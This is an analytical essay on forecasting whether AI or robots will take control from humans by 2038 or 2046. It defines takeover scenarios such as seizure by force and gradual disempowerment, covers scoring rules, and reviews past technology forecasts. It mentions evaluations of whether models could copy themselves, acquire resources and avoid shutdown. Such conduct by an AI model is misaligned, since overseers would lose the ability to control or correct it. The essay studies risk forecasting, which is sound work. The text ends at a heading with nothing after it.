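# Why the claim that robots will not dominate humans in the next two decades is hard to assess

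## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Roboticists often tell the public that robots will not take over the world, and some specify that it will not happen within the next two decades. This is a long-range forecast about something that has never happened. In Robohub's *Automation, not domination* (2014), roboticists wrote that people who learn of their profession tend to ask first when robots will become our masters, and they answered "Never!" The World Economic Forum's *No, the robots are not about to rise up and destroy us* (2016) gave a similar reassurance on the grounds that the ability to learn, imagine and reason like a human was "many years and fundamental discoveries away".

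Norbert Krüger, a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, and Ole Dolriis, a robotics lecturer there, made a version of the claim with a date. The website The Conversation first published their article, *Five reasons why robots won't take over the world* (Krüger and Dolriis, 2018), and the World Economic Forum also published it as *5 reasons robots aren't going to take over the world*.

### The argument of the 2018 article

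Four of the five reasons concern skills that robots lacked in 2018:

- Robot hands in everyday use were clumsy, and the more sophisticated hands in laboratories were fragile and still less dexterous than human ones.
- No artificial skin matched the variety of sensors in human and animal skin, and no software interpreted touch as well as a brain does.
- Even a robot with excellent hands and skin would need a way to control them. Children take years to learn this, and scientists did not understand how they do it.
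- Speech and object recognition performed well only in fairly controlled surroundings, which limited how robots could deal with people.

The remaining reason is that even if engineers solve these problems "many decades from now", people could still decide not to build such robots, and regulation could prevent their misuse. This establishes only that restraint is possible, not how probable it is.

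Krüger and Dolriis conclude that robots "will not be human-like" in the next two decades, even if some look like people. They tell readers to "stand down from any fear of a robot uprising in the near future".

Whether a machine is human-like is a separate question from whether it is in control. A robot nurse that patients mistook for a person might obey every order, while a program with no hands or face might run a country's electricity grid against the wishes of its people. The limits of robot hands therefore rule out an uprising only if a machine must match human physical and social skills before it can take control from humans. The article does not state that premise, and whether it is true depends as much on how power works in society as on engineering.

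The article also uses different time frames for different claims. "Two decades" applies to human likeness and only "the near future" to the uprising, while the title has no time limit. Reading the article as a forecast of no takeover before 2038 combines the period from one sentence with the event from another.

The article also contains a more modest expectation that could be checked much sooner. Krüger and Dolriis hoped that robots from their SMOOTH project would be working in elderly care by 2022, moving laundry and waste, offering water and guiding residents to breakfast. The team chose tasks that avoided the problems of hands, touch and manipulation. That was sensible engineering, and it illustrates that a machine can take on part of a person's job without having a person's skills. How well the four technical reasons still hold depends on what robots have become able to do since 2018.

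### Robots and the software that directs them

Engineers use the word "robot" for a physical machine. The International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with powered moving parts and enough autonomy to travel, handle objects or position them. Autonomy here means the ability to perform a task based on the machine's current state and what it senses, without human intervention. Members of the International Federation of Robotics use this definition when they compile statistics on industrial robots. IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, describes a robot in *Robotics And Robots* as a machine that senses its environment, processes the information and acts physically. The European robotics association, euRobotics, accordingly counts driverless cars and drones as robots, but not chatbots.

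An artificial intelligence (AI) system does not need a body. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines it as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence "physical or virtual environments". AI systems and robots overlap because ISO treats a robot's control system, including its software, as part of the robot. An AI model is therefore part of a robot when it controls a robotic arm in a warehouse, but not when it approves bank loans.

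Whether the claim proves true could depend on what "robots" means. Suppose that by 2038 AI software running in data centres has taken the important decisions out of human hands. Someone who reads "robots" strictly could still say that no robots had taken over, but someone who uses the word for any intelligent machine would say that the forecast had failed. The technical reasons of 2018 mostly support the strict reading, since a program in a data centre doesn't need fingers. Some of the gravest current warnings concern AI in general. In November 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a high risk of AI takeover within three years, by which he meant systems that "call the shots", as Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, and Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported from the lectures in Toronto.

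Physical and intellectual skills also advance at different speeds. Computers can do calculations far beyond any human brain, yet picking up a drink, which people do without thinking, is very hard to build into a machine. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox, and euRobotics considers it central to the field. A robot's clumsy grip is therefore poor evidence about how well its software can plan or persuade.

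### Probability, horizon and base rate

A probability turns a vague expectation into a forecast that someone can score. It also implies the probability of the opposite outcome. In an example from the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, a 75% chance of snow implies a 25% chance of no snow. Likewise, a roboticist who is 95% sure that robots will not take over by 2038 gives a 5% chance that they will.

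*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) takes the classic view of a probability as a long-run frequency. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 30% of them. Nobody can repeat the years from 2018 to 2038 many times, so for a single event the frequencies have to come from the forecaster's other predictions.

A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and the date by which people can judge it. The forecast about the care robots of 2018 had a horizon of four years, and the statement about human likeness had a horizon of twenty, ending in 2038. A person who repeats "not in the next two decades" in 2026 makes a new forecast that ends in 2046. If speakers repeat the phrase every few years without naming the final year, the end date keeps moving later and nobody can ever find the claim wrong.

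A reference class is the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one, and a base rate is how often something happened within that class. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once helped write a school curriculum in Israel. His team guessed that the work would take 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert in curriculum development, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished after eight years. The similar teams were the reference class, and 40% was its base rate of failure. The team's own guesses were based on the details of their project, which Flyvbjerg calls the inside view, while the comparison with other teams gave the outside view.

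The choice of reference class is much less obvious for robots. Krüger and Dolriis open with post-war promises of flying cars and fusion energy, two famous forecasts that did not come true. These make a very small reference class, and both were included because they failed. Estimating a base rate would also require counting the technological forecasts that succeeded. Someone could instead choose past robot uprisings as the class, find none, and conclude that the chance of robots dominating humans is zero. But Flyvbjerg concedes that a method that relies on precedent may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that finding the right class is harder when the technology is new.

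### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is badly calibrated if it rains on only 40% of the days for which they announced a 70% chance of rain. Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Foster and Hart imagine a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, since it rains on half of the days marked 50%, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

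The Brier score separates them. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced it in Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In the simple form now common for yes-or-no events, it is:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. The forecaster who knows the pattern of the rain scores 0, and the one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Foster and Hart show that the score is the sum of two parts, one measuring calibration error and the other measuring how poorly the forecaster separates unlike cases. They therefore recommend the Brier score over calibration alone as a test of expertise.

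Published Brier scores are not all on the same scale. Brier's original formula adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the score of the version that counts only one of them. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19 on the original scale. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% each time would have scored 0.42.

The score also penalizes misplaced certainty. Brier warned that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Saying "never" amounts to a forecast of 0%. If no takeover happens, a person who said "never" receives no penalty, and a person who said 5% receives a penalty of 0.0025. If a takeover does happen, their penalties are 1 and 0.9025. "Never" therefore has a lower average penalty than 5% only if the true probability is below 2.5%.

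The robot claim is about a single event, so scoring it yields only one squared error. Even in 2038, the outcome will be very little evidence of whether the people who made the claim were well calibrated or lucky.

### Why "it will not happen" needs support

The claim that robots will not dominate humans in the next two decades is a forecast that gives the event a probability close to zero, and that number needs reasons. It is a mistake to treat the claim as a default that stands until somebody proves the opposite. Researchers make the same mistake. According to the biologist Lewis Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, around half of scientific papers wrongly report a statistically non-significant result as showing that there is no effect. A study may find no effect because none exists or because the study was too weak to detect one. *Statistical significance and its critics* calls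 it a well-known fallacy to treat a failure to find evidence against a claim as evidence for it.

Nobody has proved that machines will take control by 2046, but this does not prove that they will not. It would be just as wrong to conclude that people will lose control of much more capable machines because nobody has proved that they can keep it.

Evidence can support a negative claim. Halsey describes a biologist who wants to show that a stag's heart rate is the same when it walks as when it ruts. The biologist decides beforehand that a difference under 10 beats a minute is too small to matter, then tests whether the data rule out a larger one. In both of Halsey's versions of the case, an ordinary test finds no significant difference, but the data rule out a difference that matters in only one. To assess the claim about robots in the same way, we would say in advance what a takeover, or a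 serious step towards one, would look like, and then check whether the evidence rules it out.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one view over another. It is the probability of the observation under one view divided by its probability under the other. Suppose that in 2018 one person gives takeover a 50% chance by 2038, spread evenly over the twenty years, and another gives it no chance. Eight years then pass without a takeover. The probability of this was 80% on the first view and 100% on the second, so the ratio is 1.25 in favour of the sceptic. This is weak evidence; Halsey cites a proposal to call a ratio of 8 moderately strong. The same eight years would be very strong evidence against the view of someone who had been nearly certain of a takeover by 2025.

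Sceptics may reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever predicts something unprecedented. This is reasonable, because a forecaster can start with low odds on an event and multiply them by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. In Halsey's example, a researcher who starts at three to one in favour of "no effect" and finds evidence with a ratio of 2 ends at six to one. The starting odds usually come from a base rate, so the sceptic still has to name the reference class behind them.

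The assessment therefore begins by turning the claim into questions with fixed dates and resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. The next steps are to take base rates from the record of forecasts made ten to thirty years ahead, and then to examine expert surveys and the past accuracy of the people who answer them. Comparing older predictions about robots with the robots of 2026, and looking at trends in AI and robot production, gives evidence about what machines may be able to do by 2038 or 2046. Whether capable machines would come to control people needs separate evidence. It makes sense to settle on a probability, and to decide which observations would change it, only after these steps.

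## Restating the claim as questions that can be checked

Krüger and Dolriis did not define "robots", "take over" or "uprising". General readers may not miss the definitions, but anyone making a forecast has to decide what counts as a robot, what counts as domination, how many people it must affect, and by what date.

### The four choices

The questions below use "robot" in the wide sense, which covers any AI system. Readers who want to count only physical machines can add the requirement that the system has a body.

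It is harder to say how far the machines must be responsible for the outcome. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 forecasters and specialists whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse without recovery. They counted AI as the cause if more than 80% of a panel picked in advance believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. They applied the same test to a question about deadly AI incidents. Drone attacks in Ukraine did not count, since similar violence could plausibly have happened without AI, but a terrorist's use of AI to build a much more dangerous biological weapon would have counted.

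*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a starting point for defining domination. It describes people as disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy but lose their share of economic influence, and in absolute disempowerment they struggle to meet basic needs. A critic of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* objected that "disempowerment" is too vague, because it could cover people who receive under 1% of world income but live well. Criteria based on who can change a decision avoid this problem because they do not depend on income.

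The criteria also have to mention both the power AI systems would gain and the power humans would lose. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that showing AI systems might seize vast power is not enough to show that humans would lose theirs.

"Humans" could mean everybody, most people or the population of one country. In the questions below, it means more than half of the world's people. A lower threshold, such as the population of one small country, would make the event more probable.

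The questions ask how things stand on 31 December 2046, the end date for a claim made in 2026.

### Four versions of the claim

In all four versions, "basic powers" means command of the armed forces, control of electricity and communications networks, and decisions about taxes and public spending. A panel appointed in advance decides by majority whether the criteria are met.

- Irreversible control: On 31 December 2046, AI systems exercise all the basic powers in countries that hold more than half of the world's people, and no person, company or government could take those powers back within a year. Human extinction caused by AI systems acting outside human orders also counts.
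- Seizure by force: Irreversible control exists on that date, and AI systems gained it through violence, threats of violence or deliberate damage to vital services.
- Gradual loss: Irreversible control exists on that date, and AI systems gained it without any hostile act, as people and institutions handed over one decision after another.
- Rule by a few: On 31 December 2046, in countries that hold more than half of the world's people, groups of less than 0.1% of each population hold all the basic powers by means of robots or other AI systems that obey them. The rest of the population could not remove them within a year.

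The numbers are a matter of judgement. Another writer might prefer two-thirds of the world's people, or five years instead of one, and either is acceptable if the numbers are chosen before the forecast is made.

Seizure by force is the familiar story of a robot uprising. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts such accounts of sudden takeover with newer scenarios in which humans lose control gradually. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this gradual loss could happen without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power.

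The phrase "by means of" matters when the rulers are a small group, because small groups have often ruled large populations without robots. Those rulers needed soldiers and officials, who could desert them. The criteria are met only if machines have replaced enough of these people that the rulers would stay in power even if the rest deserted.

### Which versions contain others

Seizure by force and gradual loss are both special cases of irreversible control, and they exclude each other because seizure requires a hostile act and gradual loss involves none. The probability of irreversible control must therefore be at least the sum of their probabilities. A person who gives 2% to seizure by force and 3% to gradual loss must give at least 5% to irreversible control. The figure could be higher, because machines might also gain control by fraud, which is hostile but not violent.

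Irreversible control and rule by a few cannot both be true. Each covers more than half of the world's people, so if both were true, they would overlap in at least one country. The rulers of that country could overrule the machines, but under irreversible control nobody can. The probability that most people lose control in one of these two ways is therefore the sum of the two probabilities.

The order is reversed for a reassuring forecast, so "no seizure by force" is at least as probable as "no irreversible control". The "uprising" that Krüger and Dolriis dismiss resembles seizure by force, while "take over the world" in their title could mean any of the four. Someone could consistently be 99% sure that there will be no uprising and still give irreversible control a 10% chance.

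These relations depend on the exact wording. If seizure by force meant a seizure at any time before the end of 2046, a machine revolt that people defeated in 2041 would count as seizure by force but not as irreversible control. Seizure by force would then no longer be a special case of irreversible control.

### How resolution can fail

A gradual loss of control has no obvious date. Kulveit and colleagues note that wages and other payments for labour have taken about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending is around 70%. A forecaster could use these figures to write a question, such as whether labour's share will fall below 20%. But any threshold on a smooth decline is arbitrary, and the same fall could occur if human shareholders collected the profits. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that strong growth could hide the shift in power.

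AI systems might also run society without any challenge from people, as in one scenario that *Why do we need social singularity?* describes. In that case nobody would test whether people could take their powers back, so the panel would have to judge a hypothetical. A partial remedy is to also ask whether, in the past five years, any government has overruled or replaced an AI system that exercised a basic power.

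Judges can disagree even when an event is dramatic. Rosenberg and colleagues required 80% of a panel to agree, so a catastrophe that 75% of the panel blamed on AI would not count as caused by AI. They planned to draw half the panel from global health researchers and half from long-term risk researchers, all employed by the charity that funded the study. They also had to clarify during the project that "damage" in one question did not include falls in a company's market value. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the same study, acknowledges that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

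Some outcomes could prevent anyone from scoring the forecast. Extinction would leave no judges, and judges living under irreversible control might be unable to vote honestly. Other outcomes would take too long to confirm. In the same study, a collapse counted as unrecoverable if world GDP stayed below $1 trillion, or the population below one million, for at least a million years, so no forecaster could live to see that question resolved.

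If a forecast of whether robots will dominate humans is scored only when they have not done so, the Brier penalty is always the square of the stated probability. Forecasters then minimize their penalty by answering 0%, whatever they believe.

Impatience biases forecasts in the other direction. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, observe that someone who predicts a disaster can be proved right next week, while someone who predicts none has to wait until the deadline. Anyone who values early credit more than late credit therefore gains by overstating the probability. Suppose a forecaster believes that a takeover has a 10% chance, with half of that probability in the early years, and values early credit twice as much as late credit. Under the Brier score, their formula gives a best report of (0.10 + 0.05) / (1 + 0.05), or about 14%.

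Hoga and Lehmann found this pattern on the forecasting website Metaculus. When forecasters gave an event a 25% chance, it happened 23.2% of the time if the question had a fixed date, but only 17.1% of the time if the event could happen at any point before the deadline. The difference remained when they balanced the topics and compared each of 202 forecasters with themselves. Most of these forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and Hoga and Lehmann expect the distortion to be larger for forecasts that look further ahead. They concede that a cognitive bias tied to events that can happen at any point before a deadline could produce the same pattern, but they think impatience explains it better.

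The preferred remedy is to ask about the state of the world on a fixed date and to reward forecasters only then, which is one reason to write "on 31 December 2046" in the question. But few people care much about a reward twenty years away. Asking the same question for 2030, 2035 and 2040 as well gives forecasters earlier rewards to work toward.

### What one outcome can show

Suppose one forecaster gives irreversible control a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. If people are still in charge at the end of 2046, that outcome would do little to settle the disagreement. The first forecaster gave it a probability of 0.99 and the second gave it 0.90, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1 in favour of the first. Someone who started with equal trust in both would move from 50% to about 52% in favour of the first.

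If irreversible control happened, the ratio would be 0.10 / 0.01 = 10 in favour of the other forecaster. We would learn the most from this outcome, but it might leave nobody to score the forecasts.

More questions would give more evidence. Suppose one forecaster always says 1% and the other always says 10% on a series of independent questions, so the likelihood ratios multiply. If none of the events happened, 32 questions would take the combined ratio past 20 to 1 in favor of the 1% forecaster, which is fairly strong evidence. But even if 1% is the right figure, about one event in a hundred will happen, and each one cuts the ratio to a tenth (0.01 / 0.10).

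To average over both possibilities, we can use natural logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The unit is called a nat. If 1% is right, the calculation for each question is:

- In 99 cases out of 100 nothing happens, and the 1% forecaster gains ln(0.99 / 0.90) = 0.095 nats.
- In 1 case out of 100 the event happens, and the 1% forecaster loses ln(0.10 / 0.01) = 2.303 nats.
- The average gain is 0.99 × 0.095 − 0.01 × 2.303 = 0.071 nats.

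A ratio of 20 to 1 equals ln 20 = 3.0 nats. Dividing 3.0 by 0.071 gives about 42 questions.

This is an average, and the actual result depends partly on luck. If 1% is the right figure, there is a 66% chance that no event happens over 42 questions, which puts the 1% forecaster ahead by about 55 to 1, and a 28% chance of exactly one event, which reduces the lead to about 5 to 1. If 10% is the right figure, about 21 questions are enough on average to favour the 10% forecaster by 20 to 1, because events are more common and each one shifts the odds a lot.

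Nobody has 42 independent questions about machines taking control of the world, and splitting the forecast into twenty yearly ones does not create them. One forecaster's yearly chances of no takeover must multiply to 0.99 and the other's to 0.90, so twenty years without a takeover still favor the first forecaster by a ratio of 1.1. Questions about separate countries would not be independent either, because those countries may all use the same AI systems.

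### Ways to judge forecasts sooner

If no single measurement can settle a question, a panel can decide the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes how its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) would decide whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, has arrived. The question resolves "yes" if more than half of the panel's members agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

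The vote guarantees an answer as long as the panel survives, but that answer only records opinion. Members may apply the definition differently, and a footnote on the same page gives another standard, "top human performance". Replacing members over the years could also change the result without any change in AI. Forecasters also need to distinguish between expecting 30% of the panel to vote "yes" and giving a 30% chance that a majority will.

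Intermediate questions can be answered within a few years and bear on the distant one. Rosenberg and colleagues asked eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics to look for such questions, mostly resolving by 2030. They rated each question by how much its answer was expected to improve a person's forecast of catastrophe by 2100, using the same kind of average logarithm as above. One of the highest-rated questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

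The effect is small partly because a consistent forecaster cannot expect to move far in one direction. In an example from the study, a sceptic gives catastrophe a 1% chance and an intermediate event a 20% chance. If the event happens, the sceptic's estimate of catastrophe rises to 3.37%, and if it does not, the estimate falls to 0.41%. These two figures average 1% when weighted by their chances. The small drop is the more likely result because the event has an 80% chance of not happening.

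People are also poor at predicting how they would react. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on it, they treated such disasters as a strong reason for more worry. When they spent about an hour, the median participant said the disasters would lower their estimate of catastrophe from 28.4% to 17%. One participant's estimate would have moved to 90% and another's to 6%.

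Because feedback on existential risk comes so slowly, *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes also scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements, which can be done without waiting for events. In reciprocal scoring, the method the paper focuses on, organizers divide people with strong track records into two groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to research the question honestly, the best way to predict their answer is to research it honestly too.

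Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this on 1,284 people in June 2021. They predicted ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. Some could win a prize for forecasts close to the real outcome, and others for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, who have a proven record in forecasting tournaments. A control group had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, people who predicted the panel's forecasts were about as accurate as those who predicted the outcome, and both groups did better than the control group. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each person's forecast, people who predicted the panel's forecasts did slightly worse than those who predicted the outcome.

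The experiment is encouraging, but its forecasting horizon was under a month. A review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), notes that the set-up was not quite reciprocal scoring, since participants predicted the answers of a separate expert panel. It also says the method still needs testing in other settings.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail in several ways. Friends in different groups could agree on their answers in advance, or everyone could settle on an easy guess. Forecasters might also leave out something they know if they doubt that the other group knows it. Large teams reduce this last problem. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

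A mistake that both groups share is harder to remove. If both misjudge how machines might gain control, their members can still score very well by predicting each other's error. Karger and colleagues rely on the good record of the forecasters they recruit, but that record comes mostly from questions with much shorter horizons.

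## How technology forecasts over ten to thirty years have turned out

Earlier forecasts with similar horizons are an obvious source for a base rate. Several researchers have checked old predictions about technology and found success rates from 14% to 76%. Much of that range comes from different definitions of success, so none of these figures can be used directly as the probability that a statement about 2046 is right.

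### Four checks of old forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they thought "very likely" before the end of the century. Eight experts rated the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002). They gave high marks to the forecasts of widespread business computing and satellite broadcasts to homes, and low marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

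*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked forecasts for the US Department of Defense. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), by a member of the same team, applied the same method to longer horizons and to subjects such as population and the economy. It draws on 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000.

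*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists each judged the statements in their own field.

| Study | Forecasts checked | Horizon | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 years | Average rating of "good prediction" or better | About 45% correct |
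| Fye and colleagues | 300 on technology | Mostly under 20 years | Event happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% correct up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, of which 128 on technology | 10 years or more | Same rule as Fye and colleagues | 35% correct overall, 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology | 20–30 years | Technology existed by 2020, with partial credit | Average score 0.76 |

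### Why the success rates differ

Fye and colleagues and Mullins both allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. A forecast failed if the event happened too early, just as it did if the event never happened. Mullins's data include a forecast about autonomous or robotic technology, made in 1975 for 1995. The researchers found that the event had already happened in 1961, so they recorded a failure and then excluded the forecast from the statistical tests as an outlier.

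Kott and Perconti used an easier test. They counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a tested and qualified system, a product on sale or a system in experimental use. They removed caveats from the original statements, changing "possible if research makes progress" to "will be available". Even within their study, the result depends on how strict the test is. The average score was 0.76, but 81% of the statements were at least half true, and 89% pointed to a line of research that was still active and promising.

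The two studies that used the 30% rule reached different results on whether accuracy falls with the horizon. Fye and colleagues found a steep drop after ten years, and they discarded forecasts that looked more than twenty years ahead. Mullins found success rates of 33% to 36% at every horizon from ten years upward, but the allowed margin of error also grows, from three years on either side for a ten-year forecast to nine for a thirty-year one. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at thirty. The actual forecasts succeeded 34% of the time at ten years and 36% at more than twenty, so their advantage over guessing was much smaller at long horizons.

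Mullins also found that forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for forecasts that came from asking experts. However, all but one of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Mullins concludes that every method did better than an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21% of the time on average, but the test does not support this for the experts. Mullins tested only whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, and a method that is not significantly worse is not necessarily better. Halsey describes the same mistake in scientific papers.

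The 21% is debatable because it is an average over horizons from 1 to 36 years, although every forecast in the sample looked at least ten years ahead. Averaging over 10 to 36 years raises the figure to about 25%.

### Why Muehlhauser found little to learn

At the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study and, in 2019, reviewed the wider evidence. He concluded that we can learn little from past forecasting exercises about how accurate long-range forecasts are, and he advised against drawing major conclusions from Mullins's study.

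His first complaint is vague wording. The 1964 report predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it gives no way to decide whether a chess program counts as a high-IQ machine. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) contrasts the statement that robotics "will become more important", which almost any later development would confirm, with a forecast that autonomous ground vehicles will do a defined military task by a named year.

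Precise forecasts can also be impossible to check because data are missing. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but Mullins's team found figures only for other years and had to estimate. Other forecasts concerned Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, which no longer existed. The team could check only 57% of the forecasts that had seemed specific enough to assess, and nobody knows whether the rest were more or less accurate.

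Few forecasters stated probabilities. Kahn and Wiener came close, writing that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the hundred innovations to arrive, though he admits other readings are possible. On his reading, they were far too confident. If they gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45 arrived, their Brier score was (45 × 0.01 + 55 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.45. Giving each a 50% chance would have earned a better (lower) score of 0.25.

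The lack of a baseline is perhaps the most serious problem. A forecaster can be right very often by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. To judge whether a 76% success rate is impressive, we would need to know how well an educated person, or a simple extension of past trends, would have done on the same questions at the time. Such comparisons are rarely available, and Muehlhauser doesn't find the random guesses in Fye's and Mullins's studies a convincing substitute. He adds that forecasters often had little reason to try hard, since hardly anyone planned to check their answers.

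These objections undermine both the argument that nobody should worry about robots because long-range forecasting is hopeless and the argument that we can trust roboticists because military forecasters scored 0.76.

### Forecasts about robots and forecasts about information

Kott and Perconti divided the forecasts they assessed into informational ones, about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems, and physical ones, about weapons, protection and vehicles. The informational forecasts had an average score of 0.87, and the physical ones 0.65. If a score of 0.5 or more counts as success, 36 of the 38 informational forecasts succeeded, as did 30 of the 43 physical ones. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0044). Albright found a similar pattern, in which about 80% of forecasts on computers and communication were judged correct, compared with under 50% in other fields.

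Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than those about other technologies, but they could not explain why from their data. Forecasts about robots should seemingly be less accurate than average, because robots are physical machines.

The greater accuracy of robot forecasts may be due to chance. Fye and colleagues examined nine attributes of forecasts, including the area of technology, and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

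The low average for physical technologies need not reflect failures of robot forecasts, because Kott and Perconti had no separate category for robots. They put unmanned ground vehicles in the physical group with hydrogen fuel cells, electromagnetic guns and a combat vehicle that would travel without touching the ground. The judges mostly agreed with the robot forecasts that the paper gives as examples. Seven of the nine who assessed the statement that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout called it entirely true, and six of eight said the same of an unmanned tank, gun or mortar.

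Albright suggests that computing forecasts did well because by 1967 the falling cost and rising power of computers already formed a steady trend that forecasters could extend. A robot scout benefits from that trend because much of the difficulty of building one lies in sensing and processing. A robot hand with human dexterity also needs better materials, motors and artificial skin, and Albright's explanation gives less reason to expect steady progress in these.

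How far past forecasts support scepticism about robots depends on whether the claim is about physical or information technology. Krüger and Dolriis's claim that robots will not be human-like by 2038 is mostly about bodies, and the record gives it some support, since promised physical inventions have often failed to arrive on time. The claim that no AI system will be able to run an army's logistics or a power grid is about information, where forecasts of new capabilities have usually come true. A sceptic in 1967 who predicted that none of Kahn and Wiener's innovations would arrive would have been right about 55% of the time overall, but only about 20% of the time on computers and communication.

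### Forecasts that something will not happen

The claim about robots is negative, while most of the forecasts in these studies are positive. Mullins's data contain no forecasts that something would not happen before a certain date. Kott and Perconti's list has a few, all from a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon. He expected, for example, that ground and air vehicles would not have laser weapons by 2020 and that military networks would be unable to distribute images on the battlefield. Two other sources in the list predicted an airborne laser that could destroy aircraft. Kott and Perconti did not compare the accuracy of negative and positive forecasts.

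Two older studies included forecasts that a change would not happen. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true, and predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. Technical expertise made little difference to accuracy. The other study, which Kott and Perconti summarize, covered 18 scenarios for mental health care. In 1981, forecasters expected nine of them to happen by 2011 and nine not to, and they were right about 13. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time.

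Most of these studies also start from what forecasters predicted and leave out what they missed. Kott and Perconti call this a far more profound limitation than the disagreements between their judges, because an army that fails to foresee a weapon may suffer a catastrophic surprise. The success of wireless telephony sometimes astonished even its inventors and promoters, according to *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*. In *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007) found that forecasters in the 1980s expected too much of technologies for integrating factory systems, but that industry in the 1990s adopted the internet much faster than forecasters had predicted.

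To judge the claim about robots, we would want to know how often events happened within twenty years of informed people ruling them out. None of the four main studies gives that number. We can't work it out from the share of predicted inventions that arrived, whether 45% or 76%, just as we can't use a doctor's record on patients diagnosed as ill to work out how many of the patients sent home were also ill.

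### Human-level AI in about twenty years

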